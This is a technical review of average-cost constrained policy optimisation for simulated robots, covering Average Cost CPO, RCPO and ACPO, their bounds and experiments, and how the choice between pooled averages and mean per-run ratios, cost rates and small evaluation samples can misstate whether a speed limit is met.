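$$\rho_c(\pi')-\rho_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\bar A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The bias terms cancel because, in the long run, the robot's next state has the same distribution as its current one. Unlike the discounted identity, this one has no factor of 1/(1 − γ). As in CPO, the surrogate uses the old policy's states in place of the new one's. The resulting error is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies' long-run state distributions.

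### Kemeny's constant

To finish the bound, Zhang and Ross needed to know how far the state distribution can move when the policy changes a little. Their answer uses Kemeny's constant, κ. Pick a target state at random, in proportion to how often the policy visits it, and count the expected number of steps until the robot gets there. (If the target is the current state, count the steps until it returns.) The answer is the same from every starting state. They prove that

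$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d_{\pi'},d_{\pi})\le(\kappa-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

where D_TV is the total variation distance and κ is the constant of the new policy, or the largest constant of any policy. If the new policy meets the surrogate limit and stays within the trust region, it follows that

$$\rho_c(\pi')\le b+\xi\sqrt{2\delta},\qquad \xi=(\kappa-1)\max_s\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big|\bar A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big|.$$

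A robot with two states illustrates the effect of κ. It walks at speed 1 or runs at speed 3, and at each step it either keeps its gait or switches. If it switches from walking to running with probability p and back with probability q, then κ = 1 + 1/(p + q). The average speed is 2 both when p = q = 0.5 and when p = q = 0.01. Suppose an update then raises p by 0.005 in each case and leaves q unchanged.

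| | Fast mixing (p = q = 0.5) | Slow mixing (p = q = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemeny's constant before the update | 2 | 51 |
| Surrogate average speed after the update | 2.005 | 2.250 |
| True average speed after the update | 2.005 | 2.200 |
| Surrogate error that the bound allows | 0.007 | 3.3 |

The same small change raises the average speed 40 times as much in the slow chain, because a robot that starts running there keeps running for about 100 steps. The bound is useful in the fast chain, but in the slow chain it guarantees only that the average speed stays below about 5.5, which is uninformative because the robot can't exceed 3.

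Slow mixing increases ξ by raising both κ and the advantages. The advantages rise because the bias of the running state exceeds that of the walking state by 100 in the slow chain but by only 2 in the fast one. The discounted bound has two factors of 1/(1 − γ) for much the same reasons.

Kemeny's constant also grows with the number of states, even when the chain mixes immediately. If a robot jumps at every step to one of n states uniformly at random, its next state doesn't depend on its past, but it still needs n steps on average to reach a particular state, so κ = n. A Humanoid's state consists of hundreds of continuous numbers, so for the robots in the experiments this bound is finite only in a formal sense.

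An appendix by Zhang and Ross gives a constant that works better here. The appendix covers systems that may leave some states for good, and it replaces κ − 1 with the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix (I − P + P*)⁻¹, where P is the transition matrix and P* is its long-run limit. This constant is 1 for the randomly jumping robot, however many states there are, and 50 for the slow two-state chain. But nobody can calculate it for a simulated Humanoid either. Zhang and Ross acknowledge that ξ is impractical to compute in large problems, and they treat δ as a setting to tune, with larger steps for systems that mix quickly.

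### Average Cost CPO

The algorithm itself differs from CPO in only a few places. One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for 5,000 steps and calculate the mean cost per step, ρ̂_c.
2. Train the cost critic, a neural network that predicts the bias V̄_c(s), towards the target c_t − ρ̂_c + V̄_c(s_{t+1}). Train another critic on the rewards in the same way.
3. Use the critics to estimate the reward and cost advantages of the recorded actions.
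4. Solve CPO's approximate problem with these advantages, using ρ̂_c − b as the current excess, and check the step with a line search.

Suppose the mean speed in the batch is 2.2 and the limit is 2.0, so the excess is 0.2. The robot takes a step at speed 2.6 from a state with a predicted bias of −0.5 to one with a predicted bias of 0.3. The one-step estimate of the cost advantage is 2.6 − 2.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the update makes that action less likely unless it brings enough reward.

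Setting γ = 1 in ordinary CPO would not give the same algorithm. For a robot at a steady speed of 2, the critic would have to satisfy V = 2 + V, which has no solution, so its predictions would keep rising throughout training. Subtracting the mean changes the condition to V = 2 − 2 + V, which any constant satisfies, and the constant cancels in the advantage.

In practice, Zhang and Ross combine the one-step estimates along the trajectory, weighting each step 0.95 times as much as the one before, so the weight falls below 8% after 50 steps. A perfect critic would give the correct advantage whatever the weights, so this weighting is not equivalent to discounting. But if the critic is imperfect, the algorithm may still misjudge effects that take more than a few seconds to appear.

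Slow mixing also makes the mean cost harder to estimate. In the two-state example, estimating the mean speed from 5,000 steps gives a standard error of about 0.014 if the chain mixes fast and 0.14 if it mixes slowly. The excess that the update tries to correct includes this error.

### What happens when the robot falls

A long-run average requires a run that doesn't end, but Ant and Humanoid can fall over. During training, Zhang and Ross therefore subtract a reset cost of 100 from the reward after each fall and continue the run from a random start state. A fall every 500 steps lowers the average reward by 0.2 per step, and a fall every 50 steps lowers it by 2. In ordinary training, a fall ends the episode and the robot loses all later reward; the reset cost replaces that loss. HalfCheetah can't fall, so the reset cost doesn't affect it.

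They tested the reset cost without a speed limit, using ATRPO, their average-reward version of TRPO. The size of the cost mattered little, although costs of 200 and 500 lowered the Humanoid's score. Discounted TRPO did about equally well with and without resets, so the resets probably don't explain ATRPO's lead. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1% more than TRPO with its best discount factor in tests of up to 1,000 steps, and 913% more in tests of up to 10,000. On HalfCheetah the two were about equal.

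When the constraint is a speed limit, a robot that falls often has a lower average speed in its training batch than one that runs the same way but stays up, because it restarts from near standstill after every fall. Zhang and Ross do not say that the reset cost also counts towards the speed cost. If it did, a fall every 500 steps would use up a tenth of a limit of 2.0.

### The experiment with a limit of 2.0

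Zhang and Ross trained Average Cost CPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with ten seeds each, under the limit of 2.0 on average speed. As described earlier, they tested each policy with ten deterministic runs every 100,000 training steps. For each run they recorded the total reward, and the total cost divided by the length of the run, a ratio that must be interpreted carefully when robots fall. Each point on their curves therefore summarises 100 runs by ten policies, with a shaded band of one standard deviation.

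They conclude that the algorithm learned high-performing policies while enforcing the limit on all three bodies. They report the results only as curves, with no table of final speeds and no count of the seeds or test points above 2.0.

The only comparison is with ATRPO, which does not enforce the limit. This can show that the constraint slows the robots down, but not that an average-cost algorithm slows them down better than a discounted one. The natural comparison would be with ordinary CPO, given a discounted limit of 200 and tested on average speed. The two limits coincide for a HalfCheetah running at a steady speed of 2.0, so CPO might well have matched the average-cost algorithm on that robot. ATRPO's results suggest that any benefit from using average cost would be clearest on Humanoid.

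The tested policy also differs slightly from the one the algorithm constrained. In training, the policy adds random noise to its torques, with an initial standard deviation of about 0.37. Without the noise, the same network may run faster or slower.

### Could CPO handle an average limit at all?

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, list CPO as able to handle discounted sums but not mean values. Their objection is that a critic learns a discounted value from a recursion, in which the value now equals the cost now plus γ times the value of the next state, and the mean cost of an episode has no such recursion. They considered CPO unsuitable for their experiments and left it out.

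Zhang and Ross call this a mistaken belief, and they are right on the main point. The bias function has a recursion, and the trust-region step doesn't depend on how the advantages are computed. But Tessler and colleagues were correct about CPO as Achiam and colleagues had published it, with a discounted critic and a discounted bound. The averages also differ slightly, since Tessler and colleagues limit the expected mean cost over a finite episode, while Zhang and Ross's theory covers an infinite run.

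Tessler and colleagues' Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) works around the lack of a recursion for the average cost. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains an ordinary discounted critic on the result. However, it updates the multiplier λ according to how far the average cost itself exceeds its limit. The average cost therefore sets the weight of the penalty, while the discounted cost only affects the direction of the policy update.

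"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit on average cost if every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. For a limit on torque, the paper points to the policy that applies no torque, which minimises both the discounted and the average cost. The same argument would work for a limit on speed, since the robot could stand still. However, the argument doesn't rule out other local minima in which a neural network might get stuck, and it doesn't establish how much reward the final policy earns.

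Their robot experiments limit the average torque per motor to 25%, presumably of the maximum. They trained policies for six robot bodies with PPO, for a million steps each. The table compares RCPO with PPO without a penalty.

| Body | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
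| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 24.3% | 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

RCPO ended slightly above the torque limit on three of the six bodies. Tessler and colleagues describe the results as feasible or nearly so. The weakest result was on Walker2d, where training without a penalty met the limit, while RCPO ended slightly above it with 82% less reward. On Ant, the torque ended far below the limit. Still, no single fixed penalty did well across the bodies. A weight of 0.1 brought HalfCheetah's torque down to 14% and its reward to about zero, but left Humanoid's torque at 28.5%.

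Tessler and colleagues ended by suggesting a combination of RCPO and CPO, with the discounted cost as a guide. Average Cost CPO made that unnecessary because its advantage functions are already defined in terms of the average cost.

### Average-Constrained Policy Optimization

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) introduced another average-cost form of CPO, Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, three years after Zhang and Ross. It uses the same surrogate and trains its critics in the same way. The main differences are a new bound and a new recovery step, both of which appear weak in theory.

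The bound replaces κ − 1 with σ, the largest value of 1/√(1 − λ_i) over the eigenvalues λ_i of the transition matrix other than 1. In the slow two-state chain, σ is about 7, compared with 50 for κ − 1. Agnihotri and colleagues present their bound as tighter and easier to compute, and it is tighter, but it does not always hold.

A counterexample has two states and two actions, one that switches state with probability 0.01 and one with probability 0.99. The old policy always takes the 0.01 action. The new policy does the same, except that in one state it takes the 0.99 action once in every 100 visits. The share of time spent in the other state rises from 0.5 to 0.664, a shift of 0.164. The new bound on this shift is 0.035, while the bound with Kemeny's constant is 0.25. The error in the proof is the step that bounds a quantity equal to κ − 1 by an average of the terms 1/√(1 − λ_i). The guarantee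 on constraint violation also fails because it relies on the same step.

The new recovery step mixes CPO's direction, which reduces cost as fast as possible, with one that reduces reward:

$$x=-\sqrt{2\delta}\left[t\,\frac{H^{-1}h}{\sqrt{h^{\top}H^{-1}h}}+(1-t)\,\frac{H^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\right],$$

where h and g are the cost and reward gradients and t is normally 0.75. With t = 1 this is CPO's recovery step. Agnihotri and colleagues want the recovered policy to stay close to the old one in reward, and also argue that in these tasks less reward means less cost.

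For the made-up policy from the CPO section, CPO's recovery step reduced the cost by 5 and the reward by 4. The mixed step, (−0.095, −0.015), does worse on both, reducing the cost by only 4.75 and the reward by 4.25. Whenever the gradients are accurate, mixing in the reward direction can't lower the cost faster or save reward. It could help if the cost gradient is much noisier than the reward gradient. In the experiments, t = 0.75 and t = 1 gave the best results.

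Those experiments cover the Circle and Gather tasks from the original CPO paper and two traffic tasks. In Grid the agent controls the traffic lights of a three-by-three road network, and no light may stay red for more than 5 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck it controls some of the vehicles where traffic merges, and the other vehicles may go slowly for at most 10 seconds. None of the tasks has a speed limit. Over five runs per task, the algorithm's average reward compared with its rivals' as follows:

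| Task | Gain over CPO | Gain over Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Gather | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% | 61.5% |

Agnihotri and colleagues report that their algorithm stayed within the limit on Ant-Gather and violated it no more than the other algorithms did on Point-Gather. It had more violations on Grid and Bottleneck, which they attribute to the complexity of those tasks.

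The baselines were at some disadvantage. CPO ran with γ = 0.999, higher than the 0.995 in its original tests, although Zhang and Ross had found that a higher discount factor doesn't necessarily help and can make learning less stable. The penalised versions of PPO and ATRPO used a fixed penalty weight between 0.45 and 0.60, chosen for each task, rather than a multiplier that adapts to the measured cost. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence against Lagrangian methods. The gains over CPO are large enough to be interesting, but a fair test would also tune CPO's discount factor.

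### Which algorithm came first

Agnihotri and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first practical policy-optimisation method for average-cost constraints, and say that earlier average-reward methods cannot incorporate constraints. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), repeats the claim that the algorithm is the first.

The claim doesn't hold. The 2021 appendix by Zhang and Ross contains a complete algorithm with neural networks, a violation bound and results on three simulated robots. RCPO had enforced average torque limits on six robots earlier, although not with a trust-region method. Agnihotri and colleagues may not have seen the appendix, since their 2024 reference list includes a 2020 preprint by Zhang and Ross but not the 2021 paper.

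The 2024 paper tests an average-cost trust-region method against other constrained algorithms, which the appendix does not do, and uses more varied tasks. Nobody appears to have compared the two average-cost algorithms directly, and with t = 1 they would be nearly the same.

### Convergence results of 2025 and 2026

More recent work has focused on how much data average-cost algorithms need. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that combines a Lagrange multiplier with natural gradients, the H⁻¹g directions that CPO also uses. After T steps of experience, the shortfall in average reward and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving them takes four times as much data. The best earlier rate for general policies was 1/T^{1/5}, which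 requires 32 times as much data for the same improvement.

The faster rate assumes the designer knows the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the robot's state distribution is close to its long-run form from any start. Without that knowledge, the rate is 1/T^{0.5−ϵ}, and it holds only once T exceeds roughly the mixing time to the power 2/ϵ. If the mixing time is 100 steps and ϵ is 0.1, T must exceed roughly 10⁴⁰ steps. The theory also assumes critics that are linear in fixed features, not neural networks.

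Proofs about average cost can still use discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) bounds the average cost by 1 − γ times the discounted cost plus explicit error terms, so meeting a strict enough limit on the discounted cost guarantees that the average cost meets its own limit. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) addresses uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Its algorithm comes within ϵ of both the limit and the best reward after a number of iterations that grows with 1/ϵ².

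Xu and colleagues assume that every policy eventually visits every state. This assumption easily fails for robots, since a policy might keep a standing robot standing and a running one running. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, require only that some policy connects all the states that matter. They prove that the right Lagrange multiplier still recovers the best achievable reward if there are finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm's total constraint violation over T steps grows as T^{2/3}, so the violation per step falls as 1/T^{1/3}.

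A few months later, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, improved the total to √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. They dropped the multiplier and added a running total of the agent's violations to its state. The penalty for a further violation is zero while this running total is negative, rises as it becomes positive, and then stays constant. A robot trained this way could run fast while its average speed was below the limit and slow down after exceeding it. The computation grows as S²AT^{5/2} for S states and A actions, so even 100 states, 10 actions and a million steps would take around 10²⁰ operations.

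An average limit always allows this kind of trade between slow and fast stretches, which is unacceptable for some hazards. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) therefore uses an emergency controller to keep the system out of unsafe states and a regular controller to optimise the average cost within those bounds. Both learn by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and the emergency controller learns on the faster timescale. The paper proves that the method converges.

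## Dividing total cost by trajectory length

Zhang and Ross limited the long-run average speed ρ_c to 2.0, but checked the limit on test runs of at most 1,000 steps. They divided each run's total cost by its length. The two averages are usually close if the robot stays up, but if it falls, the test average can depend on how the experimenter combines long and short runs.

### Slow starts and the 1,000-step cap

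A run begins near standstill, so the first steps pull its average down. The bias function V̄_c, which adds up the excess of cost over the long-run average, gives the size of this error for a run of T steps without a fall:

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\Big]=\rho_c+\frac{\bar V_c(s_0)-\mathbb{E}[\bar V_c(s_T)]}{T}.$$

The robot that moves at speeds 0 and 1 before settling at 2 has a bias of −3 at the start and 0 once it has settled. Its average speed is therefore 2 − 3/T, or 1.997 over 1,000 steps, so the error is negligible. Slower acceleration causes a larger error. If a robot's speed rises evenly from 0 to 2.1 over the first 100 steps and then stays there, it averages about 1.99 over 1,000 steps and passes the test, although its long-run speed is over the limit. Over 10,000 steps it averages 2.09 and fails.

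If a robot starts with a sprint, the estimate errs in the opposite direction. When Zhang and Ross plotted the speed of two Humanoids without a speed limit, the one trained on discounted reward was faster at the beginning, but its speed was much more erratic. Whether the start should count depends on how the robot is used. If it works in shifts of 1,000 steps, its slow starts are part of its average speed.

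The cap also hides late falls. The Humanoid trained on discounted reward in that plot fell after nearly 5,000 steps, so a 1,000-step test would have recorded a complete run. The Humanoid trained on average reward finished all ten of its 10,000-step runs.

### Two averages of the same ten runs

Suppose a Humanoid completes five test runs of 1,000 steps at an average speed of 1.8, and falls after 100 steps in five others, at an average speed of 2.4. Let C_i be the total cost of run i and L_i its length. There are two natural ways to get a single figure from the n runs:

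$$\bar r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{L_i},\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

The mean of the ratios, r̄, is (5 × 1.8 + 5 × 2.4)/10 = 2.10, which is over the limit of 2.0. The pooled average, ρ̂, is 10,200/5,500 ≈ 1.85, which is under it.

The mean of the ratios gives every run the same weight, so a step in a 100-step run counts ten times as much as a step in a 1,000-step run. The pooled average gives every step the same weight. The difference between them is

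$$\hat\rho-\bar r=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L_i,\,C_i/L_i)}{\bar L},$$

where L̄ is the mean length and the covariance is taken over the n runs. In the example the covariance is −135 and the mean length is 550, which gives a difference of −0.245.

If all runs have the same length, the covariance is zero and the two averages agree. This is always the case for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which can't fall. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same fact to turn tasks with episodes of fixed length H into average-reward tasks, where the best long-run average is the best expected total per episode divided by H.

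The mean of the ratios is higher than the pooled average when fast runs tend to end in early falls. It is lower when short runs end before the robot gets up to speed, and it can then be badly misleading. Suppose a robot falls from a standstill within 10 steps in half its runs and moves at a speed of 3.9 for 1,000 steps in the other half. The mean of the ratios is 1.95, which is within the limit, but the pooled average is 3.86.

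Zhang and Ross calculated the ratio separately for each test run, so their cost curves appear to show the mean of these ratios. Agnihotri and colleagues also averaged within each of ten test trajectories, then across them.

### What the two averages estimate

A classical result, the renewal-reward theorem, settles what the pooled average estimates. Imagine that someone puts the robot back at the start after every run, and that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. The total cost divided by the total number of steps then converges to

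$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[L]},$$

the expected cost of a run divided by its expected length. LibreTexts' *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages* states the general version, in which the convergence has probability 1. The reason is simple. Divide the summed cost and the summed length by the number of runs, and each becomes an ordinary mean that converges to its expectation.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same formula from the long-run state distribution. If episodes last 550 steps on average, the robot spends one step in 550 in a state that ends an episode. The long-run average cost per step is that fraction times the expected total cost per episode. For the ten-run Humanoid, this is 1,020/550 = 1.85.

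The mean of the ratios converges instead to E[C/L], the expected average speed of a randomly chosen run. A run drawn at random from the logs is equally likely to be short and fast or long and slow. But the long, slow runs contain 5,000 of the 5,500 steps, so a bystander who walks past at a random moment has a 91% chance of meeting the robot during one of them.

The theorem depends on the restarts. If nobody picks the robot up after a fall, its long-run average speed is zero, however fast it ran before.

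Capping every run at 1,000 steps also affects the pooled average, because it adds restarts. Suppose the slowly accelerating robot, whose long-run speed is 2.1, has a 1-in-2,000 chance of falling at each step. If it runs until it falls, its pooled average is about 2.05. With the cap, its mean run length drops from 2,000 steps to about 790, so slow starts take up more of its time and the average falls to about 1.97. The capped test correctly estimates the speed of a robot that someone restarts every 1,000 steps, but this robot would exceed the limit in continuous use.

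### How much run lengths vary in practice

The run lengths in the ten-run example are plausible. Zhang and Ross's ten runs of the discounted Humanoid ranged from 108 to 4,806 steps, with a mean of 883.1 and a standard deviation of 1,330. The longest run accounts for 54% of the 8,831 total steps, and the other nine average 447.

In the mean of the ratios, the longest run has a weight of 10%. If it had averaged a speed of 1.7 and the other nine 2.2, the mean of the ratios would be 2.15 and the pooled average 1.93, again on opposite sides of 2.0. (These speeds are invented, as Zhang and Ross list only the lengths.) A cap of 1,000 steps would reduce the longest run's share of the steps to about 20%, so the two averages would be closer but still not equal.

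The effect on the speed-limit experiment is probably small by the end of training. It is zero for HalfCheetah, and if the speed-limited Humanoids were as steady as the unconstrained ones trained on average reward, nearly all their test runs would have reached the cap. The effect could be larger early in training, when robots fall often, and in any comparison between the average-cost algorithm and ordinary CPO, because the discounted Humanoid might fall much more often. The choice of average could then determine which algorithm appears to meet the limit.

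### Restarts in training but not in testing

The same policy may have different average costs in training and testing. In training, a fallen robot restarts and the run continues, so the batch mean that Average Cost CPO uses is a pooled average over all steps. In testing, a fall ends the run, and averaging each run's cost-to-length ratio gives that shortened run the same weight as a longer one.

The ten-run Humanoid would therefore have a training average of about 1.85, or a little less, since training doesn't stop the long runs at 1,000 steps. The algorithm would find 0.15 to spare and might let the robot speed up, while the test curve already showed a violation at 2.10. Neither figure is a mistake. A policy that looks slightly over the limit in testing may have met the limit that the algorithm was enforcing. (The lack of random noise in testing can add to such a gap.)

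Because of the mismatch, testing can also miss a violation that training would detect. The robot that topples in half its runs passes the test at 1.95, but its training average would be at least 3.86, and the algorithm would adjust it to move more slowly.

Pooling also limits the harm from incomplete runs in training. In the earlier example, counting a 48-step fragment as an episode gave an estimate of 20.3 when the true cost was 30. The pooled average for the same batch is 61 violations in 2,048 steps, or 29.8 per 1,000.

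### Falls that make a robot look safe

The usual alternative is to leave the cost undivided. With a limit of 25 violations per episode, a robot that falls at step 200 after 25 violations meets the limit. But it speeds on 12.5% of its steps, five times the 2.5% that the same limit allows in a full 1,000-step episode. If someone restarted it after every such fall, it would commit 125 violations in 1,000 steps.

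Something like this seems to have happened in a published benchmark by Ji and colleagues, who compared their own implementations of several algorithms with older code, including OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents. They divided each reward by the reward of unconstrained PPO and each cost by the limit of 25. On the Humanoid velocity task, the older CPO code had a reward of 0.05 and a cost of 0.19, which counts as well within the limit.

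PPO earned roughly 9,100 on this task, so the older CPO earned only about 460. A Humanoid earns 5 per step for staying upright, so the average run can have lasted only about 90 steps, or less than a second and a half. CPO's cost of 0.19 is 4.75 violations, or about 5% of those steps, which is twice the share that the limit allows in a full episode. The older versions of TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had similarly low rewards, 0.05 and 0.07, and even lower costs. All three count as safe, but a Humanoid that falls almost immediately has little time to exceed the speed limit.

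Dividing by a fixed 1,000 steps, regardless of the run's length, has the same weakness because it only changes the units. It would give the ten-run Humanoid an average speed of 1.02, although no run was slower than 1.8.

### What the division hides

Dividing by the actual trajectory length removes the advantage of falling early, but the resulting average doesn't show whether the agent fell. A Humanoid that moves at 1.9 for 100 steps and then falls has the same average cost as one that moves at 1.9 for 1,000 steps without falling. For a heavy machine near people, the fall may be more dangerous than any speeding.

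Zhang and Ross plot total reward rather than reward per step, which provides a partial safeguard. A Humanoid that moves at 1.9 for a full run can earn about 7,400, compared with about 740 if it falls after 100 steps, so a reader could spot frequent falls by comparing the reward and cost curves. But total reward can be low for other reasons, so reporting the number of falls directly would be clearer.

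Dividing by trajectory length also hides total exposure. A HalfCheetah that takes 20 steps per second and breaks its speed threshold on 2.5% of them would commit 14,400 violations in an eight-hour day and 300 in a ten-minute demonstration, with the same average cost in both cases. If each violation had a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone, the expected number of injuries would be 1.44 for the day and 0.03 for the demonstration. Average cost is a rate of harm, so calculating the total harm requires multiplying it by the time the robot will run.

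### Safety Gym's cost rate

These measures describe one policy at a time. If the robot learns in the real world, the costs of every policy it uses during training matter too. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, is a set of simulated tasks for studying safety during training. Its robots navigate around hazards and fragile objects, and an unsafe step normally has a cost of 1.

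*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposes measuring average episodic reward, average episodic cost and cost rate for these tasks. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of training steps, so it includes costs from the early, poorly trained policies.

They acknowledge that the choice may be controversial, but argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events and that the rate allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. The rate also counts every cost, not only the part above the limit, which makes sense if each unsafe step carries about the same risk.

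Multiplying the cost rate by the mean episode length gives the mean episodic cost over training, which can be compared with the limit. In the published Safety Gym experiments every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 corresponded to a cost rate of 0.025. For robots that fall, however, this conversion again lets a short episode meet the limit despite a high cost rate. The robot that falls at step 200 has a cost rate of 0.125, but it passes because 0.125 × 200 = 25.

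A low cost rate doesn't mean that the robot was safe throughout training. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps. If a robot has 80 unsafe steps per 1,000 for the first 2 million steps of such a run and 10 per 1,000 after that, its final cost rate is 0.024, just below 0.025. Yet its cost per episode was more than three times the limit for the first 2,000 episodes. Training for another 10 million steps at 10 unsafe steps per 1,000 would reduce the cost rate to 0.017 but raise the number of unsafe steps from 240,000 to 340,000.

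Ray and colleagues admit that a much longer run could "average away" early violations. They also point out that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The cost rate also does not describe the final policy. If an agent commits 10 violations per 1,000 steps for 9 million steps and 100 per 1,000 for the last million, its cost rate is only 0.019, but its final policy incurs four times the permitted cost. Evaluating the final policy therefore requires its episodic cost as well as the cost rate.

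### Costs relative to PPO or to the limit

Both benchmarks combine results from tasks with very different costs, so both rescale them. They do it differently, and similar numbers can mean opposite things. Ray and colleagues divide by the results of unconstrained PPO. For the final policy they count only the excess over the limit d:

$$\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\,J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d)}.$$

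A value of 0 means the policy meets the limit, and 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. The next table gives the averages over 18 tasks, with three training seeds per task.

| Algorithm | Reward relative to PPO | Excess cost relative to PPO | Cost rate relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

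CPO's 0.593 is a serious violation. If a task had a limit of 25 violations per episode and PPO had 100, PPO's excess would be 75, and a value of 0.593 would mean about 69 violations. The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess, but their cost rates were still about a quarter of PPO's because the cost rate also includes permitted costs and all costs incurred before the algorithm had the cost under control.

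Ji and colleagues divide the episodic cost by the limit, so a value above 1 in their tables means the cost exceeded the limit. A value of 0.593 would be about 15 violations, which is within the limit. This is easier to read for a single task but less suitable for averaging over tasks, because a low cost on one task can offset a cost above the limit on another.

Averaging costs across bodies can hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms had average episodic costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average over the six bodies was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost was 2.38 times the limit on Humanoid, or about 60 violations per episode, and 1.01 times the limit on HalfCheetah. Low costs on the other four bodies, from 0.15 on Ant to 0.84 on Swimmer, brought the average below 1. Counting only the excess over the limit on each body would give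 an average violation of 23% of the limit. The excess is the better figure to average because a low cost on one body doesn't make another body safer.

### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what the reader wants to know. The last column shows each measure applied to the Humanoid example, in which five of the ten runs end early in a fall.

| Question | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
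| How fast does the robot move over its working time, if someone restarts it after each run? | Summed cost divided by summed steps | 1.85 |
| What average speed should one expect from a single run? | Mean of the ratios | 2.10 |
| How much cost does a run cause in total? | Mean episodic cost | 1,020 |
| How often does the robot fall? | Share of runs that end in a fall | 5 in 10 |
| How much cost did the robot cause while it was learning? | Total training cost, or the cost rate for training runs of similar length | not applicable |

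The pooled average is the natural choice for a limit on long-run average speed, which is what Average Cost CPO enforces. But Zhang and Ross describe their aim as keeping the average speed "over a trajectory" below 2.0, and the mean of the ratios fits that aim better. Researchers could avoid choosing one in advance by publishing the total cost and length of every test run and noting which runs ended in a fall. Readers could then calculate all of the first four measures themselves.

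## How much a few evaluation runs can show

A handful of test runs gives an estimate of a policy's cost, but the limit applies to the true expected cost. Suppose a fixed policy may average at most 25 violations per episode, and its count varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15. The mean of ten independent runs then has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7. If that mean is roughly normally distributed, the policy's chance of passing depends on its true mean as follows:

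| True mean cost | Chance that ten runs average 25 or less |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 85% |
| 23 | 66% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 27 | 34% |
| 30 | 15% |

A policy exactly at the limit passes about half the time, and more runs don't change that. A policy 20% over the limit still passes about one time in seven. To claim that a policy meets the limit, an experimenter needs to show that the results would be unlikely if the true mean were above 25.

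### The t bound

The usual tool is a one-sided confidence bound from Student's t distribution:

$$U=\bar X+t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

X̄ is the mean cost of the n runs, and s is the standard deviation of those costs. The multiplier t is larger for small n because s is then a less precise estimate. If costs are normally distributed, U is at or above the true mean in 95% of such tests.

If ten episodes have a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 15, the multiplier is 1.833 and U is 20 + 8.7 = 28.7. The sample mean is below the limit of 25, but U is above it, so the runs don't rule out that the policy breaks the limit. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would take 27 episodes to bring U below 25.

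Planning for 27 episodes would be optimistic, though. If the true mean is 20 and the true standard deviation is 15, a fresh set of 27 has only about a 50% chance of putting the bound below 25, because about half of all such samples average more than 20. This chance, called the statistical power of the test, is about 25% with ten episodes. Reaching 80% power takes about 57 episodes, or about 1,400 if the true mean is 24.

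This is a problem for constrained algorithms, which raise the cost to the limit whenever doing so increases reward. A policy with a true mean of exactly 25 passes the test only 5% of the time, whatever the number of episodes. Anyone who has to demonstrate compliance should therefore train the robot to a stricter limit than the one in the test. If the standard deviation were again 15, about 17 episodes would give an 80% chance of showing that a policy with CSPO's HalfCheetah cost of 15.5 meets the limit, although in the benchmark comparison CSPO seemed to give up reward unnecessarily by keeping its cost that low.

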